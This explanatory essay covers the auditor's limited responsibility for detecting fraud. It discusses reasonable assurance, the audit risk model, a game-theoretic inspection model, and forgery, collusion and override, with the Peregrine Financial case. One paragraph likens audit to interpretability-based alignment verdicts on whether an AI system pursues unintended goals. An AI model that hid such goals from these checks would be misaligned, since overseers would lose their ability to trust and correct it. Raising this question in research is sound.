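# Reasonable Assurance and the Auditor's Limited Responsibility for Detecting Fraud

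## What a financial audit promises about fraud

In an external audit, accountants from outside an organisation check its financial statements. The organisation's managers prepare these statements, usually once a year. They include a balance sheet of what the organisation owns and owes, a statement of what it earned and spent, a statement of cash coming in and going out, and notes explaining the figures. The auditor tests the figures against evidence such as bank letters, contracts, invoices and a count of the goods in the warehouse, then signs a report with an opinion on whether the statements follow the applicable accounting rules.

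A company pays its own auditor. In Britain the shareholders normally vote on the appointment, while at a US listed company the auditor is chosen by the audit committee, a group of directors who do not help run the business. Most listed companies must have an audit by law, and banks often ask for one before lending to a private company. The report is used by investors deciding whether to hold the shares, lenders, and suppliers who give credit, most of whom will never see the company's books. Managers know far more about the company than these readers do and often gain from flattering accounts, so the readers want someone independent to examine them.

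Most audits end in a clean, or "unmodified", opinion. US auditors write that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's position and results, while British auditors usually write that they give "a true and fair view". An auditor who finds a serious problem that managers will not fix, or who cannot get enough evidence, has to modify the opinion or decline to give one. A clean opinion covers only the accounts. The auditor has not vouched for the company as an investment or concluded that nobody there committed fraud.

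### Misstatement, error and fraud

A misstatement is a difference between what the accounts show and what the accounting rules require them to show, including a missing figure or note. Auditors classify misstatements as errors or frauds. Under the main international rule, *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), an International Standard on Auditing (ISA) from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), the distinction depends only on whether somebody acted intentionally. *Auditors Responsibility to Consider Fraud*, from Kenya's accountancy institute, ICPAK, gives a mistake in gathering or processing data as an example of error. Suppose a storekeeper reports 10,000 boxes in a warehouse that holds 9,000. The balance sheet is wrong by the same amount whatever the cause, but the misstatement is an error if he miscounted and a fraud if he took a thousand boxes home and padded the count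 to hide it.

Auditors look for material misstatements, meaning errors or omissions large or important enough to affect readers' decisions. They normally start with a numerical threshold, and a common rule of thumb for a profitable company is about 5 percent of pre-tax profit. For a company earning $100 million before tax, the threshold might be around $5 million.

A numerical materiality threshold is less useful for fraud. The IAASB explains in its guidance that a fraud small in amount may still be material because of who committed it or why. Auditors should ordinarily treat even a minor fraud by a senior manager as material, since it raises doubts about the integrity of the people who run the company's controls. Motive can also make a small fraud material. Half a million dollars of invented sales is tiny next to $100 million of profit, but it could be material if it lifted profit just past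 the figure investors expected or kept the company within the terms of a loan.

The IAASB defines fraud as an intentional act in which managers, directors, employees or outsiders use deception to gain an unjust or illegal advantage. This definition covers a lot of conduct that never affects the accounts, but auditors are concerned with two kinds of fraud that do.

One is false reporting, or "fraudulent financial reporting" in the standards. Somebody forges or alters records, leaves out transactions, or deliberately misapplies an accounting rule to deceive the people who read the accounts. The aim is usually to make the company look richer, for instance to meet an earnings target or get a bank loan, though managers also understate profit to cut a tax bill. False reporting can begin without a conspiracy. *AS 2401*, the fraud standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB),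 which regulates audits of US listed companies, gives examples of managers who tell themselves that a misstatement is only an aggressive reading of complex rules, or a temporary one that they will correct when business picks up.

The other is theft of assets, or "misappropriation". Employees pocket customers' payments, steal stock, or get the company to pay suppliers and staff who do not exist. The IAASB's newer examples include stealing digital assets by exploiting a private key. Most of these thefts are small, and employees commit many of them, but managers can also steal and are better placed to hide it.

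Theft makes a company's accounts wrong when the stolen goods stay on the books, which is what a thief who doctors the records wants. If the company discovers that a thousand boxes are missing and writes off their cost, it is poorer but its balance sheet is accurate. This is why the PCAOB limits the auditor's concern to thefts that leave the accounts materially out of line with accounting rules. Many thefts therefore fall outside what an audit is designed to find, and an auditor who misses one may have done nothing wrong.

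### How sure the auditor claims to be

In auditing, "assurance" means the confidence that checking justifies. Absolute assurance would be certainty that the accounts contain no material misstatement, and no auditor offers it. A financial audit aims for reasonable assurance, which the IAASB describes as "a high, but not absolute, level" without giving a percentage.

Limited assurance is a lower level of assurance than an audit gives, and it takes less work. Accountants give it when they review accounts without auditing them, as they often do with a listed company's half-year figures. They mostly question managers and look for figures that seem odd, and do much less testing against outside evidence than in an audit. They phrase their conclusion negatively, saying that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong. A hurried reader could easily mistake this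 for a clean audit opinion. But an accountant who looked at very little could truthfully say the same, so the assurance it gives depends on how much work the accountant did.

An auditor promises reasonable assurance that financial statements are "free from material misstatement, whether due to fraud or error." Although this wording treats fraud and error alike, the IAASB states that auditors run a higher risk of missing a material fraud than a material error (people hide fraud but not honest mistakes). It adds that the higher risk does not reduce the auditor's duty. Shareholders therefore get a somewhat weaker promise on fraud than on error.

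### Who is responsible for what

The IAASB's ISA 240 (Revised) divides the work among three groups, and paragraph 2 sets out the auditor's duty. The auditor must plan and perform the audit to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts as a whole are free from material misstatement due to fraud. This includes identifying where fraud could enter the accounts and responding to those risks. The auditor must also communicate and report on what the audit finds. The duty concerns how the auditor does the work, so an auditor who planned properly, followed up the warning signs and still missed a clever forgery has met it. Accepting flimsy evidence breaches the duty even if the accounts happen to be right.

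Paragraph 3 puts the primary responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud on the company's management and on "those charged with governance", the people who oversee management (at a large company, the board of directors and its audit committee). They are supposed to make fraud hard to commit and likely to be caught, and to build a culture in which people expect honesty of each other. A practical argument for this is that managers design the company's controls, such as who can approve a payment or change a ledger, and are there all year, whereas the auditor is there for part of the year and tests a portion of the records.

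Managers are also the people best placed to commit the worst frauds, because they can order others to bypass the controls. In paragraph 3, the IAASB relies on overseers, who have to consider whether management might override controls or manipulate earnings. How much this helps depends on the company. The PCAOB's list of people who may oversee financial reporting includes the owner of an owner-managed business, where the overseer and the manager are the same person. An outside lender to such a business has little beyond the audit to rely on.

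Under paragraph 6, the auditor may identify or suspect fraud but does not determine whether somebody committed it in law, which is a matter for courts. The PCAOB takes the same position for US listed companies. However, the auditor cannot wait for a conviction before acting. Under the IAASB's rules, an allegation counts as suspected fraud as soon as it reaches the auditor, who then has to look into it. An example is a tip on the company's whistleblower hotline that managers inflated earnings by trading with related companies.

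Public-sector auditors may have a wider mandate under the laws that govern them, extending to fraud risks beyond material misstatement. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) notes in *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* that Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act requires each audit to include procedures designed to give reasonable assurance of detecting illegal acts that directly and materially affect the figures. "Reasonable assurance" is the phrase auditors themselves use, and the statute does not require certainty either.

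### The boards that write the rules

The IAASB comes closest to writing auditing rules for the whole world. According to its fact sheet *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements*, auditors use its standards in more than 130 jurisdictions, and the fraud standard applies to audits of entities of every size. National bodies often adopt the text with additions, which Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) calls "UK pluses". The FRC (2026) published its version of the revised standard on 30 April, but British auditors follow the May 2021 edition of the FRC's *ISA (UK) 240* until the new version takes effect.

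Two bodies set auditing standards in the United States. The Auditing Standards Board of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) covers private companies, not-for-profit organisations and governments, and its current fraud rule is AU-C 240. The PCAOB covers listed companies and registered broker-dealers, and its fraud rule is AS 2401. Both rules descend from the same AICPA standard, which had a different number and first applied to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2002, according to the PCAOB's *Consideration of Fraud in a Financial Statement Audit*. The PCAOB adopted a set of AICPA standards, including this one, on an interim basis in April 2003, according to its *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, and has since amended the text. The AICPA has replaced its own version, and in August 2026 it approved another replacement, SAS No.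 151, according to its *New Auditing Standard Clarifies and Enhances CPAs’ Responsibilities Relating to Fraud* (2026).

| Audits covered | Board | Fraud rule in use in late 2026 | Revised rule applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities under the international standards | IAASB | ISA 240, before revision | Periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026 |
| UK entities | FRC | ISA (UK) 240, May 2021 edition | Periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026 |
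| US private companies, not-for-profits, governments | AICPA | AU-C 240 | Periods ending on or after 15 December 2028 |
| US listed companies and broker-dealers | PCAOB | AS 2401 | No date; staff still drawing up a project plan |

The IAASB sets its effective date by the start of an accounting period, and the AICPA by the end. For a company with a January–December accounting year, the revised international standard first applies to the 2027 audit, with a report in early 2028, and the AICPA's new standard first applies to the 2028 audit. The standards therefore take effect one year apart, although their dates suggest two. Both boards let auditors adopt the standards early. In November 2026 the PCAOB was still considering comments on whether to bring AS 2401 into line with the other two.

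The boards all ask for reasonable assurance about material misstatement and make management responsible for prevention, but they define fraud differently. The AICPA's board uses the international standard as its starting text, but its exposure draft, *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), keeps the AICPA's own definition, under which the deception must result in a misstatement in the accounts under audit. The board argued that the phrase "unjust or illegal advantage" in the international definition was too broad and could expose US auditors to extra liability, and that "unjust" was open to very subjective readings. If the storekeeper steals the boxes by deception and the company finds out and writes them off correctly, he has committed fraud under the IAASB's definition but not under the AICPA's. The AICPA's board expects little difference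 in practice, since the IAASB also directs its auditors to material misstatement. That seems right for the audit work, but the liability argument means that the board chose its definition partly with lawsuits in mind.

Artificial intelligence may need a similar promise. Interpretability is a set of methods for working out what a neural network represents and computes from its internal activity. Researchers can use it to support an alignment verdict, a stated conclusion about whether an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Someone who relies on such a verdict is in much the same position as a shareholder with an audit report, because neither can inspect the subject directly and both must trust the person who did. Auditors tell shareholders how much confidence they claim and admit that they can miss a well-hidden fraud. Should people who issue alignment verdicts based on interpretability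 also have to state what their methods cannot catch?

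## Why the promise is reasonable and not absolute assurance

The IAASB sets out the overall aims of an audit in *International Standard on Auditing 200*, published by the International Federation of Accountants. According to the standard, auditors cannot promise certainty because they cannot reduce audit risk to zero. Audit risk is the chance that the auditor gives a clean opinion on materially misstated accounts. Some of it always remains because most audit evidence is "persuasive rather than conclusive". The board gives three reasons for this: accounts contain judgments, auditors have limited ways of getting evidence, and an audit has to finish in a reasonable time at a reasonable cost.

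### What stands between the auditor and certainty

Many figures in company accounts are forecasts. A carmaker that sells cars with a three-year warranty has to record the cost of repairs in the year of sale, before the cars break down. Suppose its managers could defend any figure between $30 million and $42 million. If the company earns $100 million before tax, that $12 million range is more than twice the $5 million threshold for a material misstatement. Further testing cannot eliminate the range because the repairs have not happened yet. Managers who want a higher profit can choose $30 million. The auditor still has to assess whether the figure is reasonable and look for signs of bias, such as several estimates that all increase profit. But the IAASB acknowledges in ISA 240 (Revised) that auditors find it difficult to tell whether a misstated estimate is a fraud or an error.

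Auditors also depend on the company for much of their evidence. Before an audit starts, managers have to agree to provide all relevant records and unrestricted access to staff, but the auditor cannot be certain that they have kept to this. An auditor has no legal power to search an office, seize a phone or make anybody answer questions. If managers refuse a request, the auditor can treat the refusal as evidence and withhold a clean opinion. This puts some pressure on managers to hand over records that the auditor knows about, but it does not help with a side agreement that nobody has mentioned. Auditors are also not trained to authenticate documents, so a good forgery may get past them, particularly when several people collude to produce it.

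The last limit is economic. Accounts become less useful as they age, and every extra test costs money. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality Perspectives and Empirical Evidence*, describe reasonable assurance as accepting some risk of misstatement for the sake of economic efficiency.

A sampling example illustrates the trade-off between assurance and cost. Suppose 3 percent of a company's many thousands of invoices are wrong, and an auditor who picks a wrong one always notices. The auditor needs to check 76 invoices at random to have a 90 percent chance of picking at least one wrong invoice, 99 for a 95 percent chance, and 152 for a 99 percent chance. Every 23 or so additional invoices halve the remaining chance of missing the problem, so the first 23 cut it from 100 percent to about 50, while the 23 after the first 76 cut it only from about 10 percent to 5.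 At some point, checking another 23 is not worth the cost, and the auditor would have to check nearly all the invoices to be certain.

However, the IAASB does not accept difficulty, time or cost as a valid reason to skip a procedure that has no alternative. Paragraph 10 of ISA 240 (Revised) applies the same principle to fraud. It accepts an "unavoidable risk" that a properly planned and performed audit will miss some material misstatements, but adds that the limits of an audit do not entitle an auditor to settle for "less than persuasive audit evidence."

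Suppose a company claims to have $20 million in a bank account. An auditor who accepts a photocopied statement from the finance director, when the bank could have confirmed the balance directly, has settled for weak evidence and cannot blame the inherent limits of auditing. But if the auditor writes to the bank and a corrupt employee there sends back a false confirmation, the auditor may have done everything properly and still be wrong. This is why, under ISA 200, the later discovery of a material misstatement does not by itself show that the auditor failed to follow auditing standards.

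The limits affect some parts of an audit more than others. The IAASB singles out fraud (especially by senior managers or through collusion), dealings between related parties, breaches of law, and future events that could put the company out of business. The first three are hard to detect because somebody may be hiding the facts, and the last because the facts may not exist yet.

### The audit risk model

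The AICPA's definition connects assurance to risk. An auditor has reasonable assurance after gathering enough good evidence to bring audit risk down to an acceptably low level. US auditors have had a standard on audit risk for decades. The first version of PCAOB's *AU Section 312*, since replaced, applied to periods beginning after 30 June 1984. Journal of Accountancy's *Risk assessment merits increased auditor focus* gives the usual formula, in which audit risk is the risk of material misstatement multiplied by detection risk. Splitting the first factor in two gives the version that most textbooks use:

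audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The formula follows from the three failures that must occur in sequence for a clean opinion to be wrong. First, a material misstatement must arise, and inherent risk is the chance that one would arise if the company had no controls. The company's controls must then fail to prevent or correct it, and control risk is the chance that they fail. Finally, the auditor's procedures must miss it, and detection risk is the chance that they do. Each factor is the chance of one failure given the failures before it, so their product is the chance that all three happen.

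In practice auditors work backwards. They cannot change inherent risk or control risk, which belong to the company, so they choose a target for audit risk and then plan enough testing to reach it. Suppose the target is 5 percent. The auditor assumes the worst about inherent risk and sets it at 100 percent, and judges that the controls would miss half of all material misstatements, so control risk is 50 percent. Then:

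detection risk = 5% ÷ (100% × 50%) = 10%

Suppose 100 companies like this one would all have a material misstatement without controls, and the controls fix 50. The auditor's tests then catch 45 of the remaining 50 and miss 5, which meets the 5 percent target. Missing 5 of 50 is a detection risk of 10 percent, which in the invoice example means checking 76 invoices. If the auditor found that the controls did not work at all, control risk would be 100 percent, the allowable detection risk would fall to 5 percent, and the sample would grow to 99 invoices. If the controls were excellent and control risk were 20 percent, 46 invoices would be enough.

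The 5 percent is a share of all 100 audits, but a shareholder usually wants to know what share of clean opinions are wrong. If the 45 companies that the auditor caught all correct their accounts, all 100 companies get clean opinions and 5 of those are wrong, which is still 5 percent. If none of the 45 will correct its accounts and the auditor modifies all 45 opinions, 55 clean opinions remain, and the 5 wrong ones make up about 9 percent of them.

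The formula also shows why an audit cannot give absolute assurance. Controls can fail through human mistakes, collusion or management override, so the IAASB accepts that some control risk always exists. For the reasons above, some detection risk always exists too. The product therefore cannot be zero unless there was no chance of a misstatement arising.

The multiplication can make the result look more exact than it is. ISA 200 treats the assessment of these risks as professional judgment rather than precise measurement, and auditors may express them in words instead of percentages. It mentions a mathematical model only as something that some auditors find useful in planning. The Irish audit regulator's version, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 200* (2023), has auditors place inherent risk on a "spectrum" and assess it separately from control risk. An auditor who puts control risk at 50 percent usually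 means "moderate" and has not measured it.

Standard-setters do not give a percentage for "reasonable" either. The familiar 5 percent audit risk, which implies 95 percent assurance, owes much to the appendix of a US sampling standard, SAS No. 39. The figure was probably meant as an illustration but came to be treated as a norm. Surveys have not replaced it with an agreed figure. *Auditors' perceptions of reasonable assurance in audit work* (Law, 2008) starts by observing that auditors understand the term differently. The auditors surveyed on average rated the audit risk model highly for effectiveness, whatever their rank, gender or professional certification. That is weak evidence that the model is accurate, since auditors seldom learn about the misstatements they missed. In an experiment, audit managers added the risks instead of multiplying them as the formula prescribes, and ended up with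 less audit risk than the model implied.

### Why the model suits error better than fraud

A clerk who gets 3 percent of invoices wrong will keep doing so whether the auditor checks 50 invoices or 500. The auditor can therefore treat the error rate as fixed, estimate it, and choose a sample accordingly. Economists call this a decision problem because only the auditor is making choices, and those choices do not change the odds of an error. Cook (1996), in *Signalling Game Models of the Auditing Process*, a doctoral thesis at Edinburgh, criticises treating audits as decision problems because managers care about the outcome and can influence it. Dassiou and Glycopantis (2019), in *The importance of reputation in the auditing of companies*, accept that an audit does not affect a client's honest mistakes but call it naive to assume the same about fraud.

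Somebody committing fraud can make the false records more convincing. If 3 percent of invoices are wrong, a random sample of 76 has a 90 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the wrong invoices are forgeries and the auditor would recognise only one in ten, the chance of catching the scheme drops to about 20 percent. Detection risk is then 80 percent instead of 10, and audit risk in the worked example rises from 5 percent to 40. The auditor cannot see this from the sample, because it looks the same as a sample of genuine invoices.

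Auditors have to direct more effort to the areas where they expect misstatements, so a manager who knows this can also put the false figures in an account that seems safe. The experiment in *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?* used an audit game with several accounts and found that auditors do not naturally pay attention to this danger. If so, fraud in supposedly safe accounts could be much more common than ordinary risk assessments suggest.

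According to Cook, in 1985 Fellingham and Newman developed the first model of the strategic interaction between auditor and manager during an audit. In the model, the manager chooses how much effort to put into the company's controls, and low effort makes errors more likely. The auditor chooses whether to pay to observe that effort and then whether to modify the opinion. For some costs, neither has a single best choice, so each has to choose at random with the right probabilities, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Someone facing fixed odds, by contrast, never gains by randomising. The chance of a wrong opinion depends on what both people do, so the auditor cannot work it out from the company's error rate alone.

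*Assessing Audit Risk from Errors and Irregularities* (Shibano, 1990) divides audit risk into nonstrategic risk, which comes from accidental errors, and strategic risk, which comes from intentional misstatements by someone who is reacting to the auditor. The audit risk model was built for nonstrategic risk.

### A small inspection game

A simple game between a manager and an auditor shows how strategic risk works. The manager decides whether to commit fraud. The auditor chooses between a basic audit, which never finds this kind of fraud, and extended testing, which always finds it and costs 1 unit more. Missing a fraud costs the auditor 50 units through lawsuits and lost clients. The manager gains 1 unit from a fraud that the auditor misses and loses 4 if the auditor catches it. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice.

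| | Auditor does a basic audit | Auditor does extended testing |
|---|---|---|
| Manager is honest | Manager 0, auditor 0 | Manager 0, auditor −1 |
| Manager commits fraud | Manager +1, auditor −50 | Manager −4, auditor −1 |

If auditors always did extended testing, no manager would commit fraud and the tests would waste money. If auditors then stopped, every manager would commit fraud and auditors would want to start again. In the only stable outcome, or equilibrium, both sides randomise and neither can do better by changing.

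Let q be the chance that the auditor does extended testing. The manager's average gain from fraud is (1 − q) × 1 − q × 4 = 1 − 5q, and the gain from honesty is 0, so the two are equal when q is 20 percent. If auditors tested more often than that, no manager would commit fraud, and if they tested less often, every manager would.

Let p be the chance that the manager commits fraud. A basic audit costs the auditor 50p on average, and extended testing always costs 1, so the two are equal when p is 2 percent. At that rate, about 20 managers in 1,000 audits commit fraud. The auditors catch 4 of them and miss 16, so 1.6 percent of audits miss a fraud.

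Suppose an auditor noticed that only 2 percent of managers commit fraud and entered this in the audit risk model as a fixed inherent risk. Even if controls were useless, audit risk would be at most 2 percent, below the 5 percent target, so the auditor would conclude that extended testing was unnecessary. But the rate is low only because auditors test, and if every auditor reasoned this way, every manager in the game would commit fraud.

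More surprisingly, tougher punishment does not reduce fraud in this model. Suppose a new law raises the manager's loss on being caught from 4 to 9. The gain from fraud becomes 1 − 10q, so auditors need to test only 10 percent of the time to make managers indifferent. The fraud rate stays at 2 percent, and because auditors test less, the share of audits that miss a fraud rises from 1.6 to 1.8 percent. The fraud rate has to be the rate at which extended testing is just worth its cost to the auditor, so it depends on the auditor's costs and not on the manager's penalty. Changing the auditor's costs therefore changes the amount of fraud.

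| Version of the game | Managers who commit fraud | Auditors who do extended testing | Audits that miss a fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 2% | 20% | 1.6% |
| Manager loses 9 if caught | 2% | 10% | 1.8% |
| Missed fraud costs the auditor 100 | 1% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Extended testing costs 0.5 | 1% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Extended testing finds 80% of frauds | 2.5% | 25% | 2% |

The last row covers tests that sometimes fail. Auditors test more often, but fraud is also more common, because an extra test is less useful to the auditor, who needs a higher fraud rate to justify it. If the fraud were so well hidden that extended testing caught fewer than one in five cases, managers would commit it even if they knew the auditor would test.

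### Which assumptions drive the result

Governments still have reason to punish fraudulent managers, because the result depends heavily on the auditor being unable to commit to a level of testing in advance. If auditors could publicly bind themselves to extended testing in 21 percent of audits, managers would gain nothing from fraud and it would stop. Testing would cost each auditor 0.21 on average, compared with an average cost of 1 in equilibrium. Harsher penalties would then help, since a loss of 9 would let auditors deter all fraud by testing 11 percent of the time. Auditors in the original game cannot make this commitment because once fraud disappears, each of them saves money by skipping the test. A test that a standard-setter makes compulsory works somewhat like a binding commitment, since an auditor cannot drop it when fraud seems rare.

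The game also leaves out other people who might expose a fraud. The auditor loses 50 from a missed fraud mainly because it comes to light later, and the manager normally suffers then too. Suppose that whistleblowers or journalists expose 15 percent of the frauds that auditors miss. With a loss of 4, a manager who faces no extended testing still gains 0.85 − 0.60, or 0.25, on average. With a loss of 9, the manager loses 0.50 on average, so fraud stops even if auditors never do extended testing. Tougher penalties work in this version because managers can be punished even when the auditor misses the fraud. This version seems closer to real life, and it makes the original result look fragile.

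Another simplification is that every manager would commit fraud if it paid, though in reality many would not. If fewer than 2 percent of managers were willing, extended testing would never be worth its cost to the auditor, and the fraud rate would equal the share of willing managers. Penalties would deter these managers only to the extent that they feared being caught by someone other than the auditor.

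*Discussion of Assessing Audit Risk from Errors and Irregularities* (1990) raised similar doubts about Shibano's early research. It questioned the use of payoffs fixed from outside the model and the assumption of common knowledge, under which both players know the rules and payoffs and know that the other knows them. It also suggested that the results would change if auditors could choose the sample size or test in stages. The same objections apply to the small game. A real manager does not know what a missed fraud would cost the auditor, and a real auditor can start with a few tests and extend them when something looks wrong.

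Some of these results also hold in richer models. Dassiou and Glycopantis also find that penalties deter fraud but that the size of the penalties is not critical. In their model, the manager can offer the auditor a bribe, and an auditor who exposes fraud earns a bonus through a better reputation and higher fees. Managers stay honest if the bonus is larger than the bribe, but if the bribe is larger, the only credible equilibrium is one in which the manager commits fraud and pays the auditor to hide it. This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that the market rewards auditors who expose their clients.

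Cook's thesis adds honest errors to the game, so the auditor must divide effort between finding mistakes and preventing fraud. As in the small game, cheaper in-depth testing lowers the fraud rate. But cheaper routine testing can raise it, and measures that reduce the risk of missing errors may increase the risk of missing fraud. For some costs the game has more than one equilibrium, so Cook suggests that there may be no unique assessment of audit risk once managers react to the auditor.

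When researchers tested Fellingham and Newman's model in a series of experiments, it failed to predict a significant proportion of the behaviour they observed. The people playing auditors came closest to its predictions in the version where the theory predicts randomising. The direction of the effects in the small game is therefore more credible than figures such as 2 percent and 20 percent, which come entirely from the payoffs chosen for the example.

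## How forgery, collusion and management override defeat a sound audit

The inspection game reduced concealment to a single chance of detection. A real manager hiding a fraud has to get false figures past several separate checks, each of which works only if some assumption holds. In the simple bank account example from the last section, a company's accounts include $20 million of cash at a bank, but the true balance is $5 million because the finance director has taken the rest.

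### One balance, four checks

The auditor first traces the $20 million to the ledger, the company's running record of its transactions. If the two figures differ, somebody made a mistake in preparing the accounts. If they agree, the auditor has learned only that the company's figures are consistent with each other, because its own staff write the ledger.

The auditor next looks at the bank reconciliation, a short list explaining why the ledger and the bank's figure differ on the same day. The usual reason is timing, such as a $300,000 cheque that a supplier has not yet cashed. At a well-run company one employee prepares the reconciliation and another reviews it, and the auditor checks that both did so. The review is useful only if the two employees act independently and neither takes orders from somebody who wants a particular answer.

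The auditor then compares the reconciliation with the bank statement. A bank has no reason to overstate its customer's balance, so a statement is better evidence than a ledger, provided that the bank produced it and nobody changed it afterwards. The auditor often gets the statement from the client, and so cannot be sure that either condition holds.

The last check is confirmation, which is evidence the auditor obtains directly from a third party. The auditor writes to the bank, and a bank officer fills in the balance, signs the form and sends it back to the auditor. This is the strongest of the four checks because the client never handles the form. It still fails if the request goes to the wrong address, if somebody replaces the reply on its way back, or if the bank officer lies.

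| Check | What has to be true | How somebody can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts agree with the ledger | Staff record real transactions | A manager enters a false figure |
| Two employees handle the reconciliation | They act independently | They collude, or a manager instructs both |
| Reconciliation agrees with the bank statement | The bank produced the statement | Somebody forges it |
| Bank confirms the balance | An honest bank officer gets the request and the auditor gets the officer's reply | Somebody intercepts the post, or the officer colludes |

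If the finance director edits the bank statement to show $20 million, the ledger, reconciliation and statement will agree. An auditor without training in forged documents can then do every check before the bank confirmation properly and find nothing wrong. But the bank will confirm $5 million, so the director also needs some control over the confirmation, by intercepting the post or having a helper at the bank.

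A bank employee who is in on the fraud can send the auditor a false confirmation. Employees of Colonial Bank, an Alabama lender that failed in 2009, helped a mortgage company hide a fraud. Collusion inside the company is simpler. Two employees who are supposed to check each other's work can each agree to sign whatever the other produces, and the auditor will see two signatures on every reconciliation.

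Management override occurs when managers bypass controls that otherwise work. On the last day of the year, the finance director might enter $2 million of invented sales in the ledger, or tell a junior accountant to do it. The IAASB also lists altering reports that would reveal unusual transactions and tampering with the accounting software to hide who did what. Auditors struggle to detect override because the controls work for everybody else. An auditor can test 50 ordinary payments, find that two people approved each one, and rightly conclude that the payment control works, although the false sales entry never went through it. The IAASB gives managers' ability to override controls as the reason auditors are more likely to miss fraud by managers than by employees.

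All three methods also weaken the evidence by making separate checks depend on one person. Suppose a ledger, a reconciliation and a statement each have a 50 percent chance of exposing a clumsy fraud, independently of the others. The fraud then has a 12.5 percent chance of getting past all three. But if the finance director produced all three documents, they agree because he made them agree. The second and third may then add nothing to the first, which leaves the chance of missing the fraud at 50 percent. An auditor who counts them as three separate pieces of evidence will be much too confident.

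### How the standards describe the problem

In paragraph A12, its main statement on concealment, the IAASB explains the "unavoidable risk" in paragraph 10. It says that fraud may involve carefully organised schemes to hide it, such as forgery, deliberately leaving transactions out of the books, or lying to the auditor. Collusion makes these schemes even harder to detect, because it can lead the auditor to believe that evidence is "persuasive when it is, in fact, false."

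Paragraph 10 requires the auditor to obtain persuasive evidence. False evidence can be persuasive, so an auditor can have obtained false evidence and still have met the standard.

In the US, the AICPA's 1997 fraud standard, archived on the PCAOB's website, has nearly the same sentence on collusion, including the example of a false confirmation from an outsider who is colluding with management. When the AICPA rewrote the paragraph in 2002, it changed the subject of the sentence from "the auditor" to "the auditor who has properly performed the audit", according to the PCAOB's archived text. The addition makes explicit that such an auditor is not at fault.

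Unlike A12, the 2002 paragraph also mentions secret side agreements, auditors' lack of training in authenticating documents (a point the IAASB makes in ISA 200) and managers' ability to override controls "in unpredictable ways". The PCAOB amended the 2002 text for audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2010.

A12 is more useful than the US paragraph on what makes a fraud hard to find. It lists the fraudster's skill, how often and how extensively they manipulate the records, how many people collude, the size of each false amount, and the seniority of those involved. By this list, a fraud is hardest to find when a chief executive makes many modest forgeries with an outside accomplice, and easiest when a junior clerk works alone on one large payment. The US paragraph reads more like a defence of the auditor, while A12 could help in planning an audit.

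Neither text settles which missed frauds were unavoidable. That depends on the facts of each case, and an auditor who missed a fraud has an incentive to exaggerate how well it was hidden.

### Peregrine Financial Group

Peregrine was an American futures broker, a firm through which customers bet on the future prices of things like grain, oil and currencies. US law required it to keep customers' money separate from its own, and it supposedly held more than half of that money in one account at a U.S. Bank branch in Cedar Falls, Iowa. Its founder, Russell Wasendorf, was chief executive and sole owner. He signed a plea agreement in September 2012 admitting that he had forged bank statements and balance confirmations from the early 1990s until that July, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Default Judgment Order of Permanent Injunction and Other Ancillary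 Relief* (2013). The court also set out how far the records were from the truth:

| Date | Balance in Peregrine's records | Actual balance |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2010 | About $207 million | Less than $10 million |
| 30 March 2011 | About $218 million | Less than $10 million |
| 9 July 2012 | About $225 million | About $5 million |

Much of the detail about how he did it comes from the *Complaint Seeking Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2013), which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator of futures markets, filed against U.S. Bank over its handling of the customers' money. These details are therefore allegations. Wasendorf made the statements with Photoshop and inkjet printers, and he rented a post office box in Cedar Falls to intercept mail that auditors meant for the bank. He also told the bank to discuss the account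 with nobody at Peregrine except himself and his assistant, and the bank's computer system carried a note that he had authorised no balance confirmations on it.

Two sets of people checked the balance every year, one of them being Peregrine's outside auditor, Jeannie Veraja-Snelling, who worked alone near Chicago. She let Peregrine's accounting staff prepare the confirmation request and choose the recipient, then posted it in the envelope they gave her. It went to Wasendorf's post office box, and he forged a bank employee's signature on the reply. The CFTC (2013) permanently barred her from practising before it in an order settling its charges.

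The other was the National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulator, whose staff examined the books separately. Roth (2012), who led the association, testified in *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth* that it also mailed its requests to the box, using an address from a letter that seemed to come from the bank. He told senators that banks commonly use post office boxes for these requests, and that Wasendorf's forgeries "fooled us for longer than any of us would like."

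However, the association had already received the true balance once. According to the CFTC's complaint, a bank officer completed one of the association's forms in May 2011 and returned it with a balance of $7.1 million. She told Wasendorf and gave him a copy. He changed the figure to $218,650,550 and sent the association his own version, which it accepted. Roth's testimony does not mention the first reply.

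The fraud ended in the summer of 2012, when the association moved to an electronic confirmation system. The system did not depend on a postal address that Wasendorf controlled, but it did need his authorisation, which he gave on Sunday 8 July. The next day he attempted suicide, leaving a note that admitted the forgeries, and the branch manager told the association that the account held about $5 million. Over 24,000 customers lost most of their money, and a federal judge sentenced Wasendorf to 50 years in prison.

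The forged statements are the best candidates for something a sound audit could not have caught. The National Futures Association (2013) hired Berkeley Research Group, a consulting firm, to review its work, and the reviewers concluded that its audits were competent overall and that Wasendorf had used "convincingly forged documents". But RCM Alternatives' *PFGBest Update* (2013), a critical commentary from a futures broker, points out that the reviewers also found that the association's staff had spotted forged documents at other firms, which leaves some doubt about whether a sound audit would have missed these.

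The post office box is harder to judge. Banks do use them, so an examiner could reasonably have sent one letter there. But the address came from a document that had passed through Peregrine, so the confirmation was no more independent than the statement it was meant to test. Looking up the branch in a directory and telephoning would have taken a few minutes. The outside auditor had much less excuse, because she let the client's staff pick the recipient, and a confirmation's value depends on keeping the client out of the process.

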